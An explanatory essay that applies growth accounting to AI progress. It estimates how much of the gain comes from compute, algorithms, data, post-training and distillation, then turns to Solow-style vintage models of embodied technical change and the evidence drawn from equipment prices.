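Unlike ordinary growth accounting, this study holds productivity, A, constant. It fits one value of A for each measure of output, mainly to reconcile the units, and tests whether the inputs can account for progress without a residual. The model explains 93 percent of the variation in patents, 88 percent in papers, and between 66 and 79 percent in the performance measures. The study's performance index and the other benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than the model predicts.

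In Solow's method the excess would be productivity growth. Doubling every two and a half to three years means growth of 23 to 28 percent a year in logarithms, and computing power that doubles every two years accounts for only 7 percentage points of that. The residual would be 16 to 21 percent a year before subtracting labour's contribution.

Douglas and Verstyuk instead suspect that capital was mismeasured. K covers all American computing, and they assumed that AI's share of it stayed constant. But the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was equal to 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. They also cite an estimate that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months over that period. If output doubles once for every five doublings of compute, it would double every two and a half years at that rate, close to what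 the benchmarks show. Uncounted compute could then account for the whole residual, though the compute used for individual milestone models may have grown faster than the total available for AI research.

Algorithmic efficiency could also explain the gap. Douglas and Verstyuk define it as the ability to run the same models with less computing, and they class it as capital-augmenting. Efficient code is software, which economists count as capital, and when K is measured in operations per second, greater efficiency has the same effect as more K. If efficiency, a, enters the model as (aK)^0.2, doubling it looks like a 15 percent rise in A. If the 2.7-fold yearly gain in training efficiency estimated for language models applied to all of K, A would grow by about 20 percent a year, roughly the size of the gap. Either explanation could account for the whole gap, so both cannot hold in full, and a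 model with a single constant for A cannot distinguish between them.

### The AI sector in the national accounts

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the output of the US AI sector much as a statistical agency would, by measuring spending and correcting it for changes in price and quality. Korinek and McKelvey calculate how many hours of each type of chip the electricity used by AI data centres can power, and value those hours at rental prices. Spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, more than 140 percent a year. Physical computing capacity, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, grew faster, by more than 210 percent a year, because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar. Adjusting for chip quality in this way has its own difficulties. Quality-adjusted output grew by about 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,270 percent in 2025.

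Korinek and McKelvey do not calculate a residual, but their figures imply one. Output grew 2,290 percent in a year, or 23.9-fold, while compute capacity rose 3.1-fold, so output per unit of compute must have risen 7.7-fold. The sector has two products, inference (running finished models for users) and training, which Korinek and McKelvey count as investment in new models. They assume that each uses half of the compute, so dividing the growth in either product's output by 3.1 gives its growth in output per unit of compute.

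| 2024 | Growth in quality-adjusted output | Growth in compute | Remaining factor | Remainder's share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 39.0-fold | 3.1-fold | 12.5-fold | 69% |
| Training | 8.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.8-fold | 48% |
| Both | 23.9-fold | 3.1-fold | 7.7-fold | 64% |

The training row contains no new evidence about algorithms. Korinek and McKelvey adjust training for quality using the 2024 estimate for language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, so the 2.8-fold remainder follows from that assumption.

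Korinek and McKelvey use prices to estimate the growth in real output from inference. Their data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which collected the prices of hundreds of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, and matched the models to a composite benchmark score. Korinek and McKelvey group the models into tiers by score, take the lowest price in each tier, and link the monthly changes into an index. A new top tier enters the index a month after it first appears, so that its arrival doesn't distort the trend. The price of a token (a word fragment, the unit of sale) at constant capability fell about 35-fold a year. Answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell only 16-fold. Spending grew 2.45-fold, so real output rose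 39-fold (2.45 × 16).

This is the price version of the residual that Hulten described. The cost of a unit of compute fell by about a fifth, while the price of the output fell 16-fold. Dividing 16 by the ratio of the old compute cost to the new one gives the same 12.5.

The price version needs stable profit margins, because a seller who accepts a thinner margin lowers the price without any gain in efficiency. Korinek and McKelvey assume stable margins but acknowledge that they have little data on them. The assumption matters more because they use the cheapest model in each tier. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which competing providers can host, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores. The index can therefore fall as much as tenfold at once when the first open model enters a tier, and part of that fall may come from competition rather than efficiency.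 Open models never reached 30 percent of tokens, so the index follows a price that most users don't pay. The result also depends on the level of capability measured. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a performance milestone fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone.

The averaging method also matters when growth is this fast. The figure of 23.9 is the arithmetic mean of 39.0 and 8.8. Growth accounting normally averages logarithms, which here would give 18.5-fold growth in output and reduce the remaining factor from 7.7 to 5.9.

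Users may not value the extra quality. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on the study, gives the example of AI tools that become faster and more powerful than users have much use for. Korinek and McKelvey call the link between benchmarks and economic value uncertain. Merali's trial suggests that the link can be weak, since people using the strongest models handed in work that received lower grades than the models' own work.

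In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) also infer productivity from prices. In their model, the yearly fall in the price of AI relative to other goods approximates the difference in TFP growth between the industry that makes AI and the industries that use it. They do not divide the gain between chips and algorithms, because they consider the two too tightly integrated to price separately.

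### Why the splits cannot be set side by side

| Study | Output | Inputs | Growth in compute per year | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merali | Time professionals take over a task | Training compute of the model they used | 6.1-fold | 3.5 points of an 8.3 percent yearly saving |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | AI papers, patents and performance measures | US computing power; computer scientists | About 1.4-fold | No growth, by assumption |
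| Korinek and McKelvey | Inference and training at constant quality | Computing capacity of US AI data centres | 3.1-fold | 7.7-fold a year, implied |

Compute means something different in each row, which is why the growth rates differ so much. Better methods also fall in different columns. Merali leaves them in the residual, while Douglas and Verstyuk count the papers and patents that describe them as output. Korinek and McKelvey count the work of developing models as output in the training half of their index, and its results then appear again as cheaper inference. Only Douglas and Verstyuk include researchers as an input, so part of what they attribute to labour would count as algorithmic progress in the other two studies.

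Putting the residuals into one unit helps only a little, because the conversion depends on uncertain estimates. Dividing Merali's 3.5 percent by the saving from a tenfold increase in compute gives 0.58 orders of magnitude, or a 3.8-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency a year. That looks close to the 2.8-fold gain in the training half of Korinek and McKelvey's index, but it depends on Merali's compute coefficient. If the true coefficient were half as large, the same data would imply a gain of nearly 90-fold a year, and if it were twice as large, they would imply that algorithms had become slightly worse. Both coefficients lie well inside the confidence interval.

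## What besides better algorithms ends up in the AI residual?

A residual includes every omitted input and measurement error, so economists have spent decades trying to shrink theirs. Denison gave education its own share of growth, and Zvi Griliches treated past research spending as a stock of capital and estimated its return. Economists also had to correct for idle capacity. In a recession, firms keep machines and staff that they don't fully use, so output falls by more than measured input and the residual drops, even if their technical knowledge hasn't declined. Solow's adjustment for unemployment roughly corrected for this. Griliches and Dale Jorgenson went further in 1967, arguing that measuring inputs correctly would leave almost no residual.

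Researchers have done much less of this work for AI. Idle capacity mostly stays out of the residual, because training compute counts operations performed and an idle chip performs none. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the engineering needed to keep chips busy doesn't show up in a FLOP count, though it matters just as much for cost. Better engineering lets a lab perform more operations on the same chips, so it appears as growth in compute. But when outsiders estimate a lab's compute from its chips and the length of the run, they have to guess how busy the chips were, and any error in that guess goes into the residual.

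### Better data

Studies of AI usually measure training data by the number of tokens, which is like measuring labour by hours without regard to education. A token of clean textbook prose and a token of spam count the same. If a lab replaces the spam with textbook prose, its model improves with no change in the amount of data or compute, and these studies attribute the improvement to algorithmic progress.

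Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the recent residual comes from better training data, and that forecasters should split progress into compute, algorithms and data. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which performs far better despite having nearly the same design and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Labs also pay heavily for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled and expert-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, and Millidge believes most of it came from AI labs.

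Millidge offers this as a practitioner's judgement, without detailed evidence. The comparison is confounded because Qwen3 also went through a kind of post-training that Llama 2 did not.

Millidge proposed a better test, which is to train old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment. The researchers chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains.

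The effective-compute formula multiplies the two gains, which would give a 44-fold improvement. But the joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so either the gains overlap or the separate estimates are too high.

The experiment is also weak evidence about the largest models. By an outside estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took several hundred million times as much compute as training the experiment's models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection probably helps them more. On the other hand, nearly all the collections were selections from the same scrape of the web, so the experiment leaves out the synthetic and expert-written data that Millidge considers very important. Data quality also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than an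 older set of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the benchmarks mostly ask multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay and led the 2024 study of language models, partly agrees with Millidge. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that design changes can explain so large a gain. Better data probably explain a good part of it, but some studies that exclude synthetic data still find very fast progress, so Ho is not convinced that better data explain enough. The 2024 study did attribute most of the gain to more efficient use of data rather than parameters. Ho considers this weak support for the data explanation, because small changes in how the equation was fitted could reverse the result.

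### Post-training and distillation

Most figures for training compute cover only pre-training. If a lab then improves the model through post-training, measured output includes the improvement but measured compute leaves out what the lab used to produce it. Suppose a lab spends 100 units of compute on pre-training each of two successive models, and another 50 on post-training the second. The second model performs as well as the old recipe would have with 300 units. Effective compute has risen 3-fold and actual compute 1.5-fold, so the new methods account for a 2-fold gain. A researcher who sees only the pre-training figures would attribute the full 3-fold gain to the new methods.

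The gains from this stage are large. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a combined capability index rises about 90 percent faster from April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Some of this is ordinary algorithmic progress, since labs had to learn how to make reinforcement learning work. Separating that part from the effect of the extra compute would require figures that labs rarely publish, and Epoch AI found too few to estimate a trend. Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer, which no measure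 of training compute includes.

In distillation, a lab trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the records for the small model usually omit the compute used to train its teacher. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only DistilBERT's run is counted, but training both models took 3 percent more compute than training BERT alone. A fair count lies somewhere in between, because one teacher can serve many students, and an accountant would spread the teacher's compute over them as a firm spreads the cost of a machine over its working life.

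Distillation doesn't fit the formula C = f(A·T). It lets a lab reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't help a run as large as the biggest so far go beyond them, so the gain exists only below the frontier. This matters most for estimates of how quickly others catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits lines through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their benchmark study because they wanted to relate capability to the compute in the final run. Including distillation makes sense when estimating how soon a smaller lab could match today's best model, but it is a mistake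 to attribute the whole gain to better algorithms.

### Differences between labs

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how the 2024 language-model study's assumption that all labs are equally advanced can distort its estimate. Whitfill simplifies the scaling law to the term for data and adds ε, the amount by which a lab's methods are better or worse than the average for the date:

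ln L = ln Q − β × (ln D + d·t + ε)

As before, L is the loss, D the amount of text, t the date and d the yearly rate of progress. A researcher who can't observe ε estimates one slope for data, β, and one for time, then divides the time slope by β to get d. This works if ε is unrelated to D. But labs choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the effect of methods to data, so β comes out too high and d too low. If labs with better methods use less data because they can win with less, β comes out too low and d too high.

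Whitfill sees reasons for either pattern, but one piece of evidence suggests that d is too high. Experiments that vary the data while keeping the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Dividing the same time trend by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would cut the logarithmic growth rate by a factor of about nine, so a gain of 2.7-fold a year would shrink to about 1.12-fold.

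Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and it is hard to accept as it stands because the time trend would change too. The regression divides each year's fall in loss between growth in data and the passage of time, so giving each unit of data nine times as much credit leaves less for time. On Whitfill's numbers, data growth of about 12 percent a year would then account for the entire trend, and faster growth would imply that algorithms had been getting worse. Differences between labs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two slopes. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

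Whitfill's simulation gives a better idea of the size of the bias. It uses the dates and data sizes from the 2024 study and assumes a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the quality of a lab's methods and its data size lowers the estimate to 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 93 percent. Whitfill warns that these figures depend heavily on how much labs are assumed to differ. Still, a two- or threefold error in either direction is serious, and Ho has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 estimate.

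*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT, drops the assumption that all labs are alike. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering. They converted each score to log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) and related it to the logarithm of training compute, the release period (one of three), and the developer. They attributed whatever these factors didn't explain to the individual model.

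Ten times more compute raises the log odds by 0.79. Release in the last period instead of the first raises them by 0.69, as much as about 7.5 times more compute would (10^(0.69/0.79)). The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared progress averaged roughly 3.5-fold a year. It was uneven, since models from the middle period already show the full gain.

The differences between developers are much larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft uses it about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's best-known small models, the Phi series, were trained largely on synthetic and carefully selected text, and Millidge cites them as proof of what better data can do. The company effect is therefore also a residual, and Mertens and colleagues expect it to include the effects of data sets and teacher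 models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times more from its compute than one at the 10th.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores, but it explains far more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attributed 77 percent of the score of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to compute. For the best model in the last period, GPT-4.5, the share was 88 percent. These are shares of each model's level of performance, so they can't be compared with Merali's 56 percent, which is a share of growth. Between the two models, the log odds rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3. Ordinary growth accounting would combine the last three items and attribute a slightly negative contribution to algorithms.

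That result depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, though compute remains the largest contributor when Mertens and colleagues remove all such estimates. It also depends on using one slope for models of every size. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, the slope is 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that slope, the 5,000-fold rise in compute between the two models would add 1.7 to the log odds instead of 2.9, and estimated shared progress from the same regression is about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

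Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold. The decline ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it. So part of the 50-fold saving is compute that Nvidia had already used on the larger model.

### Error in the measure of capability

Errors in measuring output end up in the residual. Benchmarks often saturate within months, as the best models approach full marks. Further progress then no longer shows, and the residual comes out too small. Ho and colleagues addressed this with their combined score. They used 1,324 benchmark results to estimate a capability for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks, assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Harder benchmarks can then distinguish models that easier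 ones no longer separate.

Putting every test on one scale makes the measured rate of progress depend on the mix of tests, much as real GDP growth depends on the prices used as weights. Anthropic's models, for example, do better than the fitted curve predicts on a test of software repair and worse on one that uses images. The weights can also be arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

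Labs also train models for benchmarks, which makes the residual too large if the gains don't carry over to other work. Millidge compares this to tutoring a child for an exam, and suspects that Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Benchmarks reasonably leave out such knowledge, but if Millidge is right, some of the gain from better data is a change in what models are good at. Ho would lower estimates of progress only slightly to account for training for benchmarks, because models do generalise to some extent beyond them.

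Loss avoids some of these problems, but leading labs began to argue in late 2026 about how much it measures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is the loss rewritten as the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between. He reasons that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pre-training creates. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning. Their immediate concern was whether labs could use loss to agree on limits to AI development, but growth accounting for AI also requires deciding whether to measure progress by loss.

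*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports figures from Kaplan in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. Loss and benchmark scores rank these two models in opposite orders, so no conversion of units can make the residual measured by loss agree with the one measured by benchmark scores.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) measured the perplexity of the pre-trained models underlying 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then related capability to perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall, so about half the progress did not show up in pre-training loss. The result hardly changed whether Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages,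 code or other text, but it may not hold for the leading closed models.

A lab could also distort its loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Subtler changes, such as a different way of dividing text into tokens, could shift the loss without any intent to deceive.

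Studies that measure progress by loss miss post-training entirely, both the gain and the compute. Studies that measure it by benchmarks include the gain but usually not the compute, so they report faster algorithmic progress.

### How far apart the estimates are

| Study | Fall in compute needed per year | Range | Output | What else the residual contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 | Ten easy benchmarks | Better data, measured separately |
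| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Loss | Better data, differences between labs |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 38 benchmarks combined | Better data, post-training compute |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Benchmark index | Better data, post-training compute, distillation |

The first range is one standard deviation either way, the last is an 80 percent interval that reflects the researcher's judgement, and the other two are statistical. The range of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 language-model study comes from updated data and is much wider than the one first published. Studies that leave more in the residual generally report faster progress, although the studies also cover different years and model sizes.

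Epoch AI's survey of pre-training estimates found error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Comparisons between individual models can give implausible rates. About a month after xAI released Grok 4, GPT-5 matched its performance with a fifth of the training compute, which is an annual rate of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. Much of that must reflect how Grok 4 was trained, since algorithms can't have improved fivefold in a month.

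Ho still thinks that progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods and direct comparisons both support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b far outperforms GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. These results are good evidence that something other than compute has improved quickly, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from algorithms, because most of the methods leave out the same inputs and so would be wrong in the same way.

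Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the low end would compound to 64-fold and the high end to about 16 billion-fold.

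## What does it mean for technical change to be embodied in capital?

Growth accounting attributes output growth either to more inputs or to better methods. Many improvements don't fit this division, because firms can use them only by buying new equipment. Economists call this embodied technical change. Disembodied change also improves the use of equipment firms already own. An airline benefits from a more efficient jet engine only once it buys aircraft that have it, but it can use a better timetable with its existing fleet.

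Solow's 1957 method treats all technical change as disembodied, since A multiplies the output of old and new machines alike. Solow (2001) recalled in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"* that he soon suspected this grossly understated the role of investment in bringing new technology into use. He wrote a second model in 1958 and published it in 1960. In a passage that Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) quote in *Accounting for Growth*, he compared his earlier assumption to treating all progress as "something like time-and-motion study", the practice of watching workers to find quicker ways of doing a job.

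### Solow's vintage model

A machine's vintage is the date it was built. In the 1960 model, each year's machines are better than the previous year's by a factor of e^λ, where λ is the rate of embodied progress, and a machine never improves after it is built. Firms that invest I_v in year v acquire e^(λv)·I_v units of capital, measured in year-0 machines.

Each vintage has its own workers and its own production function:

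Y_v = B · (e^(λv)·I_v)^α · L_v^(1−α)

B represents disembodied progress and is the same for every vintage. Firms move workers between machines until an extra hour adds the same output everywhere. With this function, the output of an extra hour depends only on B and on the amount of quality-adjusted capital per hour, so that ratio must end up equal across vintages. Newer machines get more workers, in proportion to their quality. Adding up the output of all vintages then gives a production function for the whole economy:

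J = Σ e^(λv)·I_v
Y = B · J^α · L^(1−α)

J is the quality-adjusted capital stock. To allow for wear, one first reduces each I_v by the fraction that has worn out. The conventional stock, K, adds up the same investments without the factor e^(λv), so it counts a new machine and an old one as equal if they cost the same.

The sum is valid only if returns to scale are constant, B is the same in every plant, and a better machine does the same job as a larger number of old ones. That last condition often fails. Harper (2003), in *Technology and the Theory of Vintage Aggregation*, gives the example of one fast computer and two slow ones that together cost the same. They are not interchangeable, because two people can use the slow pair at once.

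### What happens when investment stops

Suppose a factory has 100 machines bought last year, and α is 0.3. This year's model is 20 percent better, and the manager also finds a layout that raises B by 3 percent. The workforce is constant and nothing wears out.

| Factory's decision | K | J | Gain from better machines | Gain from better layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 100 | 100 | None | 3% |
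| Replaces 50 machines | 100 | 110 | 2.9% | 3% |
| Replaces all 100 | 100 | 120 | 5.6% | 3% |

The middle row combines two vintages. The 50 old machines count as 50 and the 50 new ones as 60, so J is 110, and output rises by a factor of 1.1^0.3, or 2.9 percent.

If the factory buys no new machines, embodied progress stops for it while disembodied progress continues. The factory could still catch up later by buying the newest model and skipping those in between.

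K is 100 in every row, so an accountant who uses K would find a residual of 3, 6 or 8.8 percent, depending on how much the factory invested. But the available technology was the same in all three cases. An accountant who uses J would find 3 percent each time, which is the true rate of disembodied progress.

Greenwood and Jovanovic cite the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in Massachusetts, which added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856. Its output per hour still grew by 2.3 percent a year, a total increase of more than half. They attribute the growth to learning, a form of disembodied progress.

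The distinction also applies to AI models. A better pre-training recipe improves only the models trained with it. If labs stopped training, further progress in pre-training would have no effect on users, whereas better prompts would still improve the output of models already in use.

### Why embodied and disembodied progress look alike

If investment has grown at a steady rate for a long time, J grows faster than K by exactly λ a year. An accountant who uses K therefore finds

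residual = growth of B + α × λ

With α at 0.3, a residual of 0.9 percent a year could come from B growing by 0.9 percent a year while machines never improve, or from machines improving by 3 percent a year while B stays constant. Output, investment and labour would be the same in both cases, and in any mixture of the two.

As Harper summarises it, *The Embodiment Hypothesis* (Jorgenson, 1966) argues that Solow's two models are indistinguishable if growth is exponential. To tell them apart, economists need separate evidence about the quality of machines. *The "Embodiment" Controversy* (Hercowitz, 1997) describes the 1960s dispute between Jorgenson and Solow as one about how important embodied progress is. This matters because embodied progress raises output only if firms invest.

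In principle, economists could learn something when growth is not steady. Sakellaris and Wilson, in *Quantifying Embodied Technological Change*, describe an approximation that the economist Richard Nelson worked out in 1964:

log J ≈ log K + λ × (date − average age of capital)

When growth is steady, the average age is constant, and the remaining λ × date is a straight trend like the one in B. If firms suddenly invest more, the average age falls and J temporarily grows faster. But for decades, economists found almost no trace of this in the data. Solow recalled that embodiment "seemed to cut no empirical ice at all". One reason he gave is that the average age barely changes unless investment fluctuates a lot. Another is that if firms can cheaply add new technology to old equipment, as he had heard was common in chemical engineering, much of the progress doesn't need new capital.

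The late 1990s looked more promising. Spending on equipment and software averaged 9.6 percent of US GDP from 1995 to 1999, 3.2 points higher than in 1987–94, and TFP grew about twice as fast as in the previous twenty years. Sakellaris and Wilson note that an investment boom would raise TFP growth in this way if new equipment was better than official price indices implied. But a rise in λ would also have raised measured TFP growth, even without a boom, so the episode does not settle the question.

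In 1964 Denison called the embodiment question "of little importance for policy" in the United States, because changing the average age of capital by a year would have little effect on output. Nelson's formula supports this. With λ at 3 percent and α at 0.3, making the capital stock one year younger raises output by a one-time 0.9 percent. If the change took ten years, growth would be about 0.09 percentage points a year higher over that decade and would then return to its old rate.

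Greenwood and Jovanovic reply that this misses the point, because the best policy depends on how progress gets into machines. A subsidy to makers of capital goods can make society better off if they learn from one another's production, but if each firm already receives the full benefit of its own learning, the subsidy makes society worse off even though it may raise growth. Sakellaris and Wilson also cite research showing that obstacles to investment, such as taxes on equipment, do much more damage when progress is embodied.

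Denison's calculation correctly measures the effect of slightly newer machines, but not how much growth depends on new machines. If all progress were embodied, a country that stopped investing would soon have no growth in output per hour, even though making its capital a year younger would bring only a small gain.

### Hall's identification problem

Wear makes the problem harder. The efficiency of a machine can depend on the date at which a firm uses it, since disembodied progress helps old machines too. It can also depend on the machine's vintage, because of embodied progress, and on its age, because of wear. In 1968 Robert Hall, who later devised the market-power test of the residual, wrote efficiency as the product of these three effects. He noted that a formula without such a structure would be "so general as to be almost vacuous". If each effect changes at a constant rate, then

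efficiency = e^(g·t) × e^(λ·v) × e^(−δ·a)

where t is the date, v the vintage and a the age. The rate of disembodied progress in the use of machines is g, and the rate of wear is δ. In Solow's equation this disembodied progress is part of B, which grows by α·g because of it.

Date, vintage and age are not independent, because t = v + a. For any number c, multiplying the first factor by e^(ct), the second by e^(−cv) and the third by e^(−ca) multiplies their product by e^(c(t − v − a)), which equals 1. This leaves every machine's efficiency at every date the same, but the rates of disembodied progress, embodied progress and wear become g + c, λ − c and δ + c.

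For example, suppose disembodied progress is 1 percent a year, embodied progress is 3 percent, and machines lose 5 percent of their efficiency a year as they age. Choosing c as 2 percent changes these rates to 3, 1 and 7 percent. For a machine built in year 10 and used in year 15, the logarithm of efficiency, in percent, is 15×1 + 10×3 − 5×5 = 20 with the original rates and 15×3 + 10×1 − 5×7 = 20 with the new ones. Most progress is embodied in the first case and disembodied in the second, but even perfect data on the efficiency of every machine could not distinguish them.

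Such data would reveal only certain sums and differences of the rates. In any one year, machines are 8 percent less efficient for each additional year of age, which is λ + δ. Each machine loses 4 percent of its efficiency a year, which is δ − g. Both figures are the same under either set of rates. The data could also show that the machines of one particular year were unusually good, because changing c adds only a straight trend. Finding the average rates would require further information.

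Hall proposed measuring wear, the easiest of the three to observe, and combining the two kinds of technical change into one. The economist can then label all of it embodied or all of it disembodied. The choice of label is an accounting convention, and researchers need outside evidence on at least one of the three rates to find out which kind of progress occurred.

### Evidence from equipment prices

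Prices can provide evidence about vintage. If a dealer sells unused units of this year's and last year's models on the same day, their date and age are the same, so any difference in price should reflect a difference in quality. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, used this principle to compile price indices for 22 types of equipment, drawing mainly on the Sears mail-order catalogue. His index fell much faster relative to consumer prices than the official one did, which suggested that the official index had missed a great deal of improvement in quality.

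Harper points out a weakness in this method. A machine's price depends on everything it will earn over its life, not only on what it can produce now. Buyers expect the older model to become obsolete sooner, so they pay less for it than its current productivity would justify, and the price difference between the two models overstates the improvement. Gordon warned that his index also includes changes unrelated to technology. When energy prices rise, for example, people buy more expensive air conditioners that use less electricity, even if manufacturers could have made them all along.

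*Growth Accounting When Technical Change Is Embodied in Capital* (Hulten 1992) was the first paper to use Gordon's data to measure embodied progress. Hulten divided the official price index by Gordon's and found that the equipment used in US manufacturing improved by 3.44 percent a year between 1949 and 1983. Embodied progress accounted for about 20 percent of the growth in the residual. He also estimated that the best available equipment was as much as 23 percent more efficient than the average equipment in use, which is about six years of progress at 3.44 percent a year.

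In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) used the same price data to study the whole US economy. They measured q, the number of constant-quality machines that a given amount of consumption could buy. A rise in q can mean either that machines have improved or that the same machines have become cheaper to make. Solow explains that aggregate data can't separate the two, since in both cases the same labour produces more productive capacity.

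In their model, long-run growth in consumption per hour of work is

(growth of z + ε × growth of q) ÷ (1 − ε − σ)

where z represents neutral progress, ε is the elasticity of output with respect to equipment, and σ is the elasticity with respect to buildings and other structures. Oulton (2004), in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, sets out their figures for 1954 to 1990. Neutral progress was 0.39 percent a year, q grew by 3.21 percent, ε was 0.17 and σ was 0.13. The top line of the formula is therefore 0.39 + 0.17 × 3.21, or 0.94. Dividing by 0.7 adds the further investment that higher output makes possible, which brings growth to 1.34 percent a year. Progress in equipment supplied 0.55 of the 0.94, or 58 percent. Because Greenwood and colleagues measure output in units of consumption, the same share applies to long-run growth in output per hour. Greenwood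 and Jovanovic repeated the calculation with q growing by 4 percent a year and obtained 63 percent.

### Why 20 percent and 58 percent can both be right

Hulten found nearly the same rate of improvement in equipment as Greenwood and colleagues did, so their results differ because of the accounting. Hulten reports a share of the residual, which is the growth that remains after subtracting the contribution of capital growth. Greenwood and colleagues report a share of all long-run growth, because their formula attributes the additional investment to the technology that made it possible.

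They also measure output differently. Hulten adjusts both output and capital for quality, so a better machine counts as more production by the firm that makes it. This raises output growth and enlarges the residual against which he measures embodied progress. Greenwood and colleagues do not adjust output for quality. According to Sakellaris and Wilson, it also mattered that Hulten used gross output, which includes the value of purchased materials, whereas Greenwood and colleagues used value added. Hulten's figure covers only manufacturing.

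Oulton recalculated the result of Greenwood and colleagues as a share of TFP growth. Conventional accounting weights q by equipment investment as a share of output, which averaged 7.3 percent, instead of by the elasticity of 17 percent. The contribution of equipment then falls from 58 to 38 percent with the same data.

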